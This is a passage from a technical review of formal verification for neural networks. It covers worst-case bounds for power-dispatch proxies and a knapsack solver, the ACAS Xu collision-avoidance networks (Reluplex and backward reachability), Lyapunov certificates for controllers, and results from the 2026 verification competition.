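| Buses | u | Gradient search | Best found | Certified | Solving time |
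|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 | 20% | 1.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 0.5 s |
| 118 | 20% | 6.0 | 69.1 | 69.1 | 59 s |
| 300 | 1% | 562 | 564 | 564 | 166 s |
| 300 | 5% | 572 | 651 | 651 | 2.9 h |
| 300 | 20% | 572 | 583 | 9,290 | unfinished |
| 1,354 | 0% | 381 | 381 | 26,000 | unfinished |
| 1,354 | 20% | 571 | 579 | 235,790 | unfinished |

The solver found the exact worst gap for every domain on the two smaller grids, for domains up to u = 5% on the 300-bus grid, and for none on the 1,354-bus grid. On that largest grid, the certified bound at u = 20% is about 400 times the worst gap found, so an operator learns from these results only that some loads cost at least $579,000 more than necessary.

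The worst gap the solver found on the 300-bus grid at u = 20%, 583, is certainly too low. That domain contains the one with u = 5%, where the worst gap is at least 651, so the worst gap at u = 20% must also be at least 651. Anyone who treated the best value found as the worst case would wrongly conclude that the proxy does better on a wider range of loads.

Chen and colleagues call the gradient search highly effective, and the results on the larger grids support this. On the 1,354-bus grid at u = 20%, it found a gap of $571,000 in 76 seconds, while the solver alone had reached only $360,000 after six hours. But on the 118-bus grid, where the exact answer is available, the search found less than a tenth of the true worst gap. The true worst gap on the 1,354-bus grid could therefore be much larger than the one the search found.

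The worst gap can also jump when the domain widens slightly. On the 118-bus grid, it rose from $14,000 at u = 5% to $69,000 at u = 10%. Penalties for line overloads may explain this, but the paper does not separate them from generation costs.

The one-level form was up to three times as fast as the two-level form on the cases that at least one of them solved. With u = 2% on the 300-bus grid, for example, it took 421 seconds instead of 1,303. On the cases that neither solved, it lowered the certified bounds by only 3% to 14%. Both forms use the same loose relaxation of the network, which probably accounts for most of the remaining gap.

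### The knapsack problem

Chen and colleagues tested a nonconvex problem, the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items whose total weight stays within a limit. A network gives each item a score, and a repair step adds items in order of score until the next one doesn't fit. The selection is never too heavy, but it can be worth far less than the best one. The weight limit and the item values can vary by up to u within the domain.

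With 10 items, the solver found the exact worst loss in under a second. With 50 items, it took 89 seconds at u = 1% and 643 seconds at u = 10%, but did not finish at u = 20%. With 80 items, it took 1,928 seconds at u = 1% and 5,998 seconds at u = 5%. At u = 20%, it still had a gap of 1,350% after six hours.

The repair step helps explain why such small problems are so hard. A grid of binary variables encodes the sorting by assigning each item to a position, which takes 6,400 variables for 80 items. As a result, the sorting can dominate the verification problem even though a computer can do it in microseconds.

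### Certifying each dispatch as it is made

A proxy doesn't need a proof over all inputs if its answer to the current input can be proved good enough. Linear programming allows this because every minimisation problem has a dual, a maximisation problem whose feasible solutions all give lower bounds on the minimum cost.

For the two generators, the dual amounts to choosing a price λ per MWh. The lower bound is the price times the load, minus the most profit each generator could earn at that price. At λ = 28 and a load of 80 MW, A could earn 18 × 60 = $1,080 by running at full capacity and B could earn nothing, so no dispatch can cost less than 28 × 80 − 1,080 = $1,160. The true minimum is $1,200. If the proxy's dispatch costs $1,350, the lower bound guarantees that it is at most 1,350 − 1,160 = $190 too expensive.

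Any price λ gives a valid bound, so a second network can predict λ, and a poor prediction only loosens the bound. On a real grid, the second network predicts a price for the power balance and one for each line, and simple formulas give the other dual variables. Van Hentenryck reports that such bounds fell short of the true minimum by 0.2% to 0.5% on average, based on 5,000 test cases for each of three grids with 1,354 to 6,470 buses. In the worst 1% of cases, the shortfall was at least 2.0% to 3.7%, depending on the grid, and the largest shortfalls were between 7% and 14%.

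A hybrid solver released in October 2025 deals with these rare cases by combining the two networks with a conventional solver. It repairs the proposed dispatch and computes the lower bound. If the gap between the repaired dispatch's cost and the bound is within a threshold set by the operator, it returns the dispatch. Otherwise, it calls the conventional solver. The extra cost therefore never exceeds the threshold. With a threshold of $170 in the example above, it would call the conventional solver even though the dispatch's true extra cost is only $150, because the bound allows for up to $190.

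The developers tested the hybrid on 240,000 load patterns per grid, enough to cover a day of hourly dispatch under 10,000 scenarios. Proxies of this kind have average gaps below 1%. The next table gives the hybrid's speed-up over the conventional solver at three thresholds. The first number in each pair is for ordinary training, and the second is for training that penalises only the part of a gap above 1%.

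| Buses | Solver alone | Networks alone | Threshold 0.5% | Threshold 1% | Threshold 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,354 | 90.8 s | 0.03 s | 168 / 1.9 | 589 / 1,783 | 1,646 / 2,164 |
| 2,869 | 199.7 s | 0.09 s | 109 / 50 | 333 / 388 | 1,673 / 1,799 |
| 9,241 | 711.2 s | 0.64 s | 82 / 64 | 707 / 925 | 959 / 1,113 |

The solver times assume a perfect split across 24 processors, while the networks ran on a GPU.

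The timings also roughly indicate how often the hybrid called the solver, assuming those calls took about as long as the average case. With the 1% training and a 1% threshold, it called the solver for about 0.2% of the load patterns on the 2,869-bus grid and about 0.02% on the other two grids. On the 1,354-bus grid, tightening the threshold to 0.5% raised the share to about half, which is why the speed-up there drops to 1.9. The training had not penalized gaps below 1%.

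### Guarantees in advance and on arrival

A bound over the whole input domain can be computed before the proxy is deployed and adds nothing to its running time, but Chen and colleagues could not obtain a useful one for the 1,354-bus grid. The hybrid guarantees a gap of at most 1% on a 9,241-bus grid, using two networks with 7.4 million parameters in total. The guarantee doesn't require analysing the networks, so their size and type of unit hardly matter. It also isn't limited to a particular input domain. If unusual loads lead to poor predictions, the gap exceeds the threshold and the solver takes over.

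The hybrid does not guarantee its speed. The speed-ups are averages over test loads from one distribution. On a day unlike the training data, most load patterns might need the solver, and a batch that usually takes under a second on the 9,241-bus grid could take about 12 minutes. An operator who needs an answer within a fixed time therefore still depends on the solver's worst-case running time.

The method also needs a dual that gives tight bounds, which linear programs have. For AC-OPF, Van Hentenryck proposes using the dual of a convex approximation. If the approximation's minimum cost is 3% below the real one, even a perfect dispatch would have a computed gap of at least about 3%, so with a 1% threshold, every case would go to the solver.

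Fallbacks also work outside power grids. In *CASP* (2026), a learned model shrinks an optimisation problem by ruling out parts of the solution. If the reduced problem has no feasible solution or takes too long to solve, a classical algorithm with a proven approximation ratio takes over. The result is always feasible and within a fixed factor of the optimum, even if the model's predictions are poor.

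### Load shedding after a network switches lines

When wildfire risk is high, a grid operator may switch off lines that could start a fire. Choosing the lines is a hard optimisation problem that takes more than 15 hours to solve on a 118-bus grid. In *Maximal Load Shedding Verification for Neural Network Models of AC Line Switching*, Chevalier, Starkenburg and colleagues (2025) trained neural networks to make the choice. Once the chosen lines are off, the generators adjust to serve as much load as the remaining lines allow, and the operator disconnects the rest, which is called load shedding.

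The researchers looked for the inputs that lead to the most load shedding even after the best possible adjustment. This is also a two-level problem, but the shortcut of Chen and colleagues does not work here because the outer level maximises the load shed while the inner level minimises it. If any adjustment were allowed, the solution would be to disconnect every customer. Instead, the inner minimisation can be replaced by its dual, a maximisation with the same value, which can then be merged with the outer maximisation.

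The researchers replaced the AC equations with a convex relaxation to get a usable dual, but this relaxation can only understate the load shed. They then searched for a local maximum, which may miss worse inputs. The result is therefore the worst value observed and not a certified bound, even though the paper's title uses the word "verification". They leave an upper bound to future work.

On each of three grids, the tests covered four networks with up to 9.6 million parameters and let loads vary by up to 25% either way. After each line was rounded to on or off and the result was recomputed with the full AC equations, the case found by the search had 1.1 to 1.6 times as much load shedding as the worst of 100 random samples on the 14-bus grid, 2.6 to 3.6 times as much on the 24-bus grid and 1.2 to 1.4 times as much on the 118-bus grid. The search took 1 to 31 seconds.

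A hundred samples is a weak baseline. On the 118-bus grid, the researchers also discarded samples for which the adjustment problem had no solution. In many of these, the network had switched off a large number of lines, so the discarded samples may have been among the worst.

The search tended to raise active power demand, as expected, but to lower reactive power demand, which normally makes a grid easier to run. The researchers suggest that low reactive demand leads the network to switch off more lines, leaving too few for the high active demand. Testing only the heaviest loads of both kinds would miss this combination.

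These figures measure total load shedding, not just the part caused by the network's mistakes. An exact solver might also disconnect many customers under the same conditions, because the objective balances served load against fire risk. Comparing the network with an exact solver would require running the 15-hour calculation at the worst inputs.

### The largest correction a repair can need

In the University of Vermont poster *Quantifying the Worst-Case Projection Error in DC-OPF Proxy Neural Networks*, Tekeler (2026) bounds the size of the repair. The projection error at a given input is the distance from the network's output to the nearest permitted dispatch, and it is zero if the output already meets every limit. The worst-case error is the farthest the final dispatch can be from the one the network proposed.

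The outer level again maximises what the inner level minimises, so Tekeler also uses duality to merge them. The merged problem contains products of dual variables and the network's outputs, so it is no longer a MILP. Gurobi solves it by splitting the variables' ranges, and a verifier from the CROWN family bounds the network's outputs.

Unlike the load-shedding search, this method gives a certified upper bound. It found the exact worst case for grids of 3 and 14 buses. On a 37-bus grid, the smallest gap between the largest error found and the certified bound was 55%.

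## Aircraft collision avoidance and feedback controllers

When a network steers an aircraft, each decision changes its next input, unlike in dispatch, where a network's decision has no effect on the loads it receives next. A series of individually reasonable steering decisions can therefore still end in a collision. ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most studied examples.

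### Forty-five networks and five advisories

ACAS Xu advises an aircraft (the ownship) on whether to turn away from another (the intruder). Its designers calculated the best advisory for each situation in advance and stored the results in a table of more than 2 gigabytes. Aircraft computers have much less memory; *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) gives 512 megabytes for a recent flight management computer. An early prototype therefore replaced the table with 45 neural networks that need less than 3 megabytes in total.

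Each network has 300 ReLUs in six layers and takes five inputs: the distance and direction to the intruder, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, and the speeds of both aircraft. The previous advisory (five options) and the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation (nine values) determine which network to use. The network scores five advisories: "clear of conflict", which requires no turn, and a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

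*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked these networks against ten properties. Under Property 3, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and flying toward the ownship. The input domain covers distances of 1,500 to 1,800 feet, directions within about 3.4 degrees of straight ahead, nearly opposite headings, and speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the ownship and 960 for the intruder. The violation is the amount by which the "clear of conflict" score falls below the other four, and the property holds if no input in the domain produces a violation.

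### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex either finds an input that violates the property or proves that none exists. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear constraints. Simplex starts with values that satisfy all the equations but may lie outside their permitted ranges, then corrects the out-of-range values one at a time. Reluplex also treats each ReLU's input and output as separate variables, whose values may temporarily violate the ReLU function.

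Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals |x|. They ask whether some x between 0 and 1 gives an output between 0.5 and 1. Every value starts at 0.

1. The output is too low, so Reluplex raises it to 0.5. The output is the sum of the two ReLUs' outputs, so the first ReLU's output also has to rise to 0.5.
2. The first ReLU now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which don't match. Reluplex raises the input to 0.5.
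3. That input is x itself, so x becomes 0.5 and the second ReLU's input becomes −0.5. Its output of 0 is already correct.

All the constraints now hold, so x = 0.5 is a solution, and no case splitting was needed. On the ACAS Xu networks, Reluplex split a ReLU into its on and off cases only after repairing it five times. It also tightened the bounds on the variables as it ran. Splitting about 10% of the ReLUs was often enough to determine whether each of the others was on or off.

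### What Reluplex proved and refuted

The researchers ran 171 checks, because some properties apply to many of the networks and others to only one.

| Property | Requirement | Proved | Refuted | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Distant, much slower intruder: score for "clear of conflict" at most 1,500 | 41 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | Same situation: "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 1 | 35 | 0 |
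| 3 | Intruder ahead and approaching: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | Slower intruder ahead, flying away: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, 6, 9, 10 | One particular advisory throughout a region | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 0 | 1 | 0 |

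A network can violate a property without being at fault. Katz and colleagues judged the 35 violations of property 2 acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory, even when the intruder is far away. The violation of property 8 was a real disagreement with the original table. Simulations had already shown it, and the researchers planned to correct it by retraining.

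Proving property 1 for 41 networks took about 110 hours. These checks are now much faster. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that three programs each settled all 186 checks in a slightly larger set, proving 139 and refuting 47, with a limit of 116 seconds per check.

Katz and colleagues acknowledge that Reluplex is not guaranteed to be sound in practice, because rounding errors can build up in its floating-point arithmetic. A verifier can address this by producing a proof that a separate program checks. *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests ways of shortening such proofs on several sets of networks, including the ACAS Xu networks.

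### A correct advisory can come too late

Property 3 shows that a proof about one advisory can guarantee little about the safety of a whole flight. Two aircraft that are 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more will meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. Bak and Tran, whose study of whole encounters is discussed below, count any horizontal distance under 500 feet as a near mid-air collision if there is no vertical separation. For aircraft at the same altitude, property 3 therefore guarantees a turn that comes too late to prevent a near mid-air collision. A proof of safety has to start much earlier in the encounter and include the aircraft's motion and all later advisories.

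Proving that a network matches the original table doesn't prove that following the table prevents collisions. Christensen and colleagues combine a network with a small table of the inputs it gets wrong. The system checks the small table first and uses the network only if it finds no entry. The researchers tested every grid point of two simplified, open-source versions of ACAS X, so the combined system matches the original table at all of them. In the best designs, the network alone matched the table for at least 97% of the data, and the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the full table for horizontal advisories and more than ten times smaller for vertical ones. An earlier version of the method covered continuous regions instead of single grid points, but it also guaranteed only agreement with the table.

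### Working backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran (2022) analysed complete encounters in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory instantly and exactly, constant speeds, and an intruder that flies in a straight line. These assumptions favour the system, so sensor noise or a slow pilot can't explain any collision that occurs under them.

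An encounter begins with the aircraft more than 60,760 feet apart, which is outside the system's range. The system then issues an advisory every second. Bak and Tran started from the collisions and worked backwards:

1. They divided all possible collision states into cells by position, speed and heading. Their coarsest grid had about 1.27 million cells, which also recorded the previous advisory and whether the aircraft had been flying at the same altitude.
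2. For each cell, they calculated where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. The motion is linear for a fixed turn rate, so this calculation is exact.
3. They ran the networks on those earlier states and kept only the states in which the system would really have given the advisory in question.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, which proves the collision unreachable, or until the aircraft were more than 60,760 feet apart, which completes a path to a collision.

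Step 3 would normally require a proof about the network over a continuous set of states. Bak and Tran avoided this by rounding each state to a grid before giving it to the network. All states in a grid cell receive the same advisory, so the network needs to run only once per cell. The method works for networks of any size or type, but a proof of safety applies only to the system with rounding. When the search found a path to a collision, they replayed it without rounding. If the aircraft no longer collided, they made the grid finer and tried again.

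### The collisions they found

With the full range of speeds, the method usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the collisions also occurred without rounding. In one, a fast intruder approaches a slow ownship from behind. The ownship is already moving clear of the intruder's path when the system turns it back into danger. In another, the advisory changes from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder passes directly behind the ownship. At that point the angle giving the intruder's direction jumps from −π to π, which Bak and Tran consider a strong candidate for the cause.

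They then limited the ownship to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second and proved that the rounded system has no collisions. The proof covered 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. The original system has a collision with the ownship at 964.1 feet per second, only about 36 feet per second below the bottom of that range.

This proof checks for collisions only once per second, so it doesn't strictly rule out a collision between checks. Two aircraft closing at 2,400 feet per second could cross the whole 1,000-foot-wide collision zone in that time. Because the proof covers every starting distance, it would probably detect a collision in a very similar encounter starting at a slightly different distance.

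Random simulation seldom produces these cases. Bak and Tran ran 100 batches of 1.5 million encounters each, the number developers had used to evaluate the original system. They spread the starting conditions evenly over the permitted ranges. For aircraft at the same altitude, the average was 17.07 collisions per batch, or one in about 88,000 encounters. For aircraft that started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, or one in about 21 million, so at least 93 of the 100 batches contained no collision.

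The simulations also underestimated how fast the ownship can be flying in a collision. In the different-altitude encounters, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 343.0 feet per second, compared with 964.1 in the backward search. An engineer who relied on the simulations could have set a minimum safe speed that was much too low.

### Regions that a system never leaves

An encounter between two aircraft ends after a few minutes, but a controller that keeps a drone level may run indefinitely, so control engineers cannot analyze every step individually. They instead prove an inequality about a single step that, applied repeatedly, covers all later steps.

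Suppose a quantity x should stay near 0 but grows by 20% per step if left alone. A network with two ReLUs pushes it back:

π(x) = 1 + ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(x + 1).

This equals −x for x between −1 and 1. Beyond that range, the controller pushes with its full strength of 1. The next state is g(x) = 1.2x + π(x), which gives

- g(x) = 0.2x if x is between −1 and 1;
- g(x) = 1.2x − 1 if x is above 1;
- g(x) = 1.2x + 1 if x is below −1.

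A forward-invariant set is a region that the system never leaves once it is inside. To show that the interval from −c to c is forward-invariant, a verifier must prove

−c ≤ g(x) ≤ c for every x from −c to c.

For c = 4, the largest value of g(x) is 1.2 × 4 − 1 = 3.8 and the smallest is −3.8, so the inequality holds. A state that starts in the interval is still there after one step, and therefore after every later step. If every unsafe state lies outside the interval, the system stays safe forever. For c = 6 the inequality fails, because g(6) = 6.2. The largest interval that works is −5 to 5, because the controller's full push exactly cancels the growth at its endpoints.

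For c = 4, bounding 1.2x and π(x) separately gives an upper bound of 5.8, which is too loose to prove the inequality. Splitting the interval at −1 and 1 instead gives the exact maximum of 3.8.

### Functions that fall along every path

Forward invariance doesn't show that x settles down. If the next state were always −x, every interval from −c to c would be forward-invariant, but x would jump back and forth forever. A Lyapunov function V rules this out. It acts like a store of energy that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and lower after every step. The verifier must prove

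V(g(x)) − V(x) < 0 for every x in the region except the target.

In the example, V(x) = |x| works. The difference is −0.8|x| when |x| is at most 1 and 0.2|x| − 1 when |x| is larger, so it is negative whenever 0 < |x| < 5. Therefore, x approaches 0 from any starting point between −5 and 5.

V can also be a neural network; for example, |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). Li and colleagues combine the controller, the dynamics and V into a single function, so a verifier from the CROWN family can bound the whole inequality at once.

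At the target itself the difference is exactly zero, so the strict inequality can't hold there, and close to the target even a small looseness in the bounds defeats the proof. Li and colleagues therefore allow a small tolerance. One of their examples requires

V(g(x)) − V(x) + 0.1V(x) < 0.000001.

This means that V(g(x)) is less than 0.9V(x) + 0.000001, so V must fall whenever it is above 0.00001. The system gets very close to the target, but the proof doesn't show that the system reaches it. Requiring V to fall by 10% per step also shrinks the region that a verifier can certify. In the one-dimensional example, the limit drops from 5 to about 3.3.

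With two or more state variables, the certified region is the set of states with V ≤ c, where c is small enough for the whole set to fit inside a box where V falls everywhere. The box itself isn't certified, because the system could leave it through a side where V is low.

### Certificates from 2025 and 2026

Ladner and colleagues describe two sets of control problems from the 2026 competition. The first, cersyve, has two to six state variables and networks with about 1,000 to 4,000 parameters. Its 12 checks test whether a learned safety certificate respects the system's constraints and is forward-invariant over the whole bounded state space. Verifiers proved six and refuted six. The second set concerns a quadrotor drone that moves in two dimensions, with six state variables and a listed network size of 275 parameters. Each of its 80 checks tests whether the Lyapunov condition holds in a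 ring-shaped region, c₁ < V(x) < c₂.

These problems have far fewer inputs than the dispatch networks, which took up to 1,485 loads. One reason is probably that a verifier often has to divide the state space finely to prove the inequality near the target. Dividing each of six variables' ranges into 100 parts would produce a trillion cells, although a good verifier can discard most of the space in much larger pieces.

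Researchers often train the controller and the certificate together, which makes the proof easier, but a regulator who receives a finished controller can't do this. *Toward AI Trustworthiness* (Song, Wang and Yang, 2026) looks for forward-invariant sets for finished controllers. A box in the original state variables is seldom invariant, because the true invariant regions have curved boundaries. The paper therefore trains an invertible network that maps the states into new coordinates, where a box is more likely to be invariant. α,β-CROWN then checks whether the box is invariant, and the inverse mapping turns it into a curved region of the original space.

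Song and colleagues found a proven set for all 45 of their test systems, while the comparison method found none. This difference is only weak evidence that their method is better, because they had adapted the comparison method from one that adjusts the controller during training. More importantly, their search succeeded without changing any of the controllers.

### When the dynamics model is wrong

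All these proofs depend on g, which includes a model of how the system responds to the controller. Suppose that x in the example actually grows by 30% per step instead of 20%. Starting from 4, it moves to 4.2, 4.46, 4.80, and keeps growing. The proof for the interval from −4 to 4 was correct for the model, but it doesn't hold for the real system.

A verifier can account for such errors. If the real next state may differ from g(x) by up to w, the verifier must prove that g(x) stays inside the interval and at least w from either end. Among certified intervals in the example that are at least as large as −1 to 1, larger ones tolerate less error.

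| Interval | Largest g(x) | Model error tolerated per step |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| −2 to 2 | 1.4 | 0.6 |
| −4 to 4 | 3.8 | 0.2 |
| −5 to 5 | 5.0 | 0 |

With 30% growth, the model's error is 0.1|x|. This reaches 0.4 at x = 4, twice the maximum error allowed for the interval from −4 to 4. The interval from −2 to 2 remains safe because the error there is at most 0.2.

It is hard to find a value of w that is certain to be large enough. In the quadrotor problems, a small ReLU network replaces the equations of motion so that the verifier does not have to handle sines and cosines. A certificate for that network applies to the original equations only if someone also bounds the difference between the two over the whole region. Chevalier and Chatzivasileiadis computed such a bound for networks that approximate the AC power-flow equations. But the quadrotor equations are only a model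 of a real drone, and flight tests can show only the largest error observed so far. The problem is greater for AI agents that act in environments nobody can describe with a few equations.

Model errors affect proofs and counterexamples differently. Engineers can replay one of Bak and Tran's collisions in a more realistic simulator, with sensor noise and delayed turns, and see whether it still happens. Their proof for fast aircraft can't be transferred this way, because adding noise, delays or an intruder that turns would require a new proof over a larger set of possible paths.

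## How network verifiers performed in the 2026 competition

In most of the studies so far, the researchers who developed a method also chose the networks, hardware and time limits for testing it. The International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) allows a fairer comparison, because its organisers run every verifier on the same problems. Thirteen verifiers took part in 2026.

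### Rules and leading programs

A check consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A benchmark is a set of related checks whose time limits normally add up to at most six hours. Most checks have a limit between 20 seconds and 20 minutes. All programs ran on rented machines of equal cost, and ten of the thirteen used a machine with a 24 GB graphics processor.

A correct proof or counterexample earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" scores nothing. Guessing raises a program's score only if more than 15 out of 16 guesses are right. The best program on each benchmark gets 100 points for it, and the others get a proportional share, so the maximum over the 24 main benchmarks was 2,400.

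α,β-CROWN won with 2,344 points and settled 3,164 of the 3,373 main checks, or 94%. Second place, with 2,279 points and 3,108 checks, went to vibecheck from Stony Brook University. Its two developers had an AI coding agent, Claude Code, write the program over two months, mostly with Anthropic's model Opus 4.8. PyRAT (1,814 points) and NeuralSAT (1,726) came next. According to Ladner and colleagues, the best programs again combined bound propagation on GPUs with branch and bound.

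The entry SuperSimple gives an idea of how much the branching adds, because it doesn't split any cases. It runs a gradient search for counterexamples and then tries CROWN and α-CROWN. It found 1,007 valid counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 valid counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. Two-thirds of SuperSimple's counterexamples came from a single benchmark of small sentence classifiers, so a simple search is probably less effective in general than these totals suggest.

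### Proved, refuted and unsettled checks

The table gives the results of α,β-CROWN on 14 of the 24 main benchmarks.

| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Checks | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone stability | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Two-level lattice | 17,000–67 million | 2 | 32 | 20 | 12 | 0 |
| Database and video streaming | 33,000–37 million | 1–308 | 194 | 194 | 0 | 0 |
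| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Indoor objects, moving camera | 466,000–7.4 million | 5,376 | 100 | 93 | 6 | 1 (1%) |
| AC power flow | 4,000–680,000 | 22–402 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 (1%) |
| Image generators | 500,000–68 million | 5 | 21 | 8 | 12 | 1 (5%) |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 (12%) |
| Digits and small images | 575,000–1.1 million | 784–3,072 | 180 | 25 | 127 | 28 (16%) |
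| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 200 | 127 | 33 | 40 (20%) |
| Traffic signs, binary weights | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 45 | 0 | 36 | 9 (20%) |
| Certified training | not listed | images | 60 | 27 | 11 | 22 (37%) |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 (39%) |

On the other ten benchmarks, it left only six object-detection checks unsettled and gave one wrong answer. Of its 208 unsettled checks overall, 207 involve networks that process or generate images, and the other is an AC power-flow check.

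These shares depend heavily on which checks the proposers selected. The α,β-CROWN team proposed the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and vision-transformer benchmarks and left out checks that plain CROWN-type bounds could already prove, so the unsettled shares on those benchmarks are higher than they would be for randomly chosen images.

### The AC power-flow benchmark

The benchmark ml4acopf comes from the Georgia Institute of Technology and Los Alamos National Laboratory, with Van Hentenryck among its proposers. Its networks take the active and reactive loads and predict a solution to AC-OPF, using only ReLUs. A second group of layers then calculates how much the prediction violates each constraint. These layers contain squares, sines, cosines and sigmoids (S-shaped functions). The proposers built these layers into the network because the standard format for specifying properties had no trigonometric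 functions.

The checks cover four types of constraint:

- power balance, meaning that the net power at each bus equals the total flow into its lines;
- thermal limits on the lines;
- limits on each generator's active and reactive power;
- limits on the size of each voltage.

Power balance is an important addition, because the certificates of Giraud and colleagues did not cover it.

| Program | Proved | Refuted | Unsettled |
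|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 62 | 6 | 1 |
| vibecheck | 60 | 6 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 45 | 3 | 21 |
| PyRAT | 34 | 6 | 29 |
| NNV | 16 | 3 | 50 |

α,β-CROWN finished 49 of its 62 proofs in less than four seconds each, and the slowest took 308 seconds. Its counterexamples came even faster. The proposers had adjusted the load changes and violation thresholds until a simple gradient search no longer found violations easily, yet α,β-CROWN found all six in under 0.6 seconds each.

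This result is much better than that of Giraud and colleagues, who used the same verifier but often obtained very loose certified bounds. The difference is probably mainly because each ml4acopf check covers small changes around one load profile with a known feasible solution, while Giraud and colleagues allowed every combination of loads from 60% to 100%. The thresholds also depend on how easily a search could exceed them, not on what a grid can tolerate. A grid operator could not combine the 62 proofs to calculate a maximum violation for a normal day.

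### Why parameter count is a poor guide

α,β-CROWN proved all 18 checks on VGG-16, even though that network has about 1,900 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Some of the checks allow only one pixel to change, so nearly all of the network's internal values change little or not at all. Others allow all 150,528 input values to change, but Ladner and colleagues do not state by how much.

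The drone-stability network has just 275 parameters, but only α,β-CROWN and vibecheck proved any of the 68 true claims about it. PyRAT proved none, although it had proved 15 of the 18 claims about VGG-16. The competition's benchmarks differ from one another in several ways at once, but some of them help to separate the factors that matter more than size.

**Unstable neurons.** The ReluSplitter benchmark takes existing networks and rewrites them so that they compute the same function with more unstable neurons. Suppose a ReLU's input ẑ is always between 1 and 3, so that the unit is always on and its output equals ẑ. The same output can be written as

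2 + ReLU(ẑ − 2) − ReLU(2 − ẑ).

Both of these ReLUs can be on or off. CROWN's straight-line bounds allow an output of up to 2.5 at ẑ = 2, although the true output is 2. The function, its inputs and its worst case have not changed, but the verifier now has to split cases to get an exact answer. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck settled all 120 checks in this benchmark, while PyRAT settled 78% and NNV 48%.

**Number of inputs.** With few inputs, a verifier can divide the input domain instead of splitting ReLUs. Cutting two ranges into 1,000 parts each gives a million small boxes, and the bounds on each box are usually tight. With 3,072 inputs, halving every range would give 2³⁰⁷² boxes. The small number of inputs helps explain why five programs settled every check on the two-input lattice networks, which have up to 67 million parameters. Many of those parameters are zero, which also makes the networks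 easier to analyse than their size suggests.

α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 checks on the indoor-object networks, which have up to 7.4 million parameters and 5,376 inputs. But the checks allow the camera to move by only about a hundredth of a millimetre or turn by a few ten-thousandths of a degree, so few ReLUs are likely to switch. The safety certificates for control systems cover a whole state space, but for much smaller networks.

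The bounds for each layer depend on those for the previous layer, so looseness can build up through a deep network. The competition did not isolate the effect of depth. The CIFAR-100 classifiers have 17 and 19 convolutional layers, yet α,β-CROWN settled 80% of their checks. Networks with only one hidden layer can also be hard to verify. One benchmark encodes logic puzzles in such networks, and the verifier has to determine whether each puzzle has a solution. NNV and a related program, n2v, both failed to prove any of that benchmark's 50 true claims, but both proved all 45 true claims about convolutional networks that estimate the remaining life of aircraft parts.

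**Type of nonlinearity.** A vision transformer divides an image into patches and combines information from them through attention, which multiplies weights computed from the image by other quantities computed from the same image. A verifier must therefore bound products of two uncertain quantities, as it must for AC power. It must also bound the softmax that produces the weights, which divides exponentials by their sum. To make verification possible, the proposers used only two or three layers with three attention heads each and replaced the usual normalisation step with a simpler one. The networks label 60% and 62% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and each check lets every colour value change by at most 1/255 of its range.

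The traffic-sign networks contain a function that jumps from −1 to 1 at zero. Straight lines enclose such a jump poorly, and no program proved any claim about these networks. α,β-CROWN settled nearly all the checks on the AC power-flow networks, even though they contain several kinds of smooth nonlinear functions. In those networks, the nonlinear formulas come only at the end, and the loads vary little.

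### Image classifiers trained for certification

Certified training puts bounds such as CROWN or interval bounds into the training objective, as Giraud and colleagues did for power grids. Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained six image classifiers this way and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Standard accuracy is the share of images that a network labels correctly. Certified accuracy is the share that it labels correctly and for which the verifier proves that the label stays correct however the colour values change, by up to ε each.

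| Images and ε | Network | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Normal | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Wide | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Normal | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wide | 57.74% | 34.60% | 1.32% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Normal | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | Wide | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

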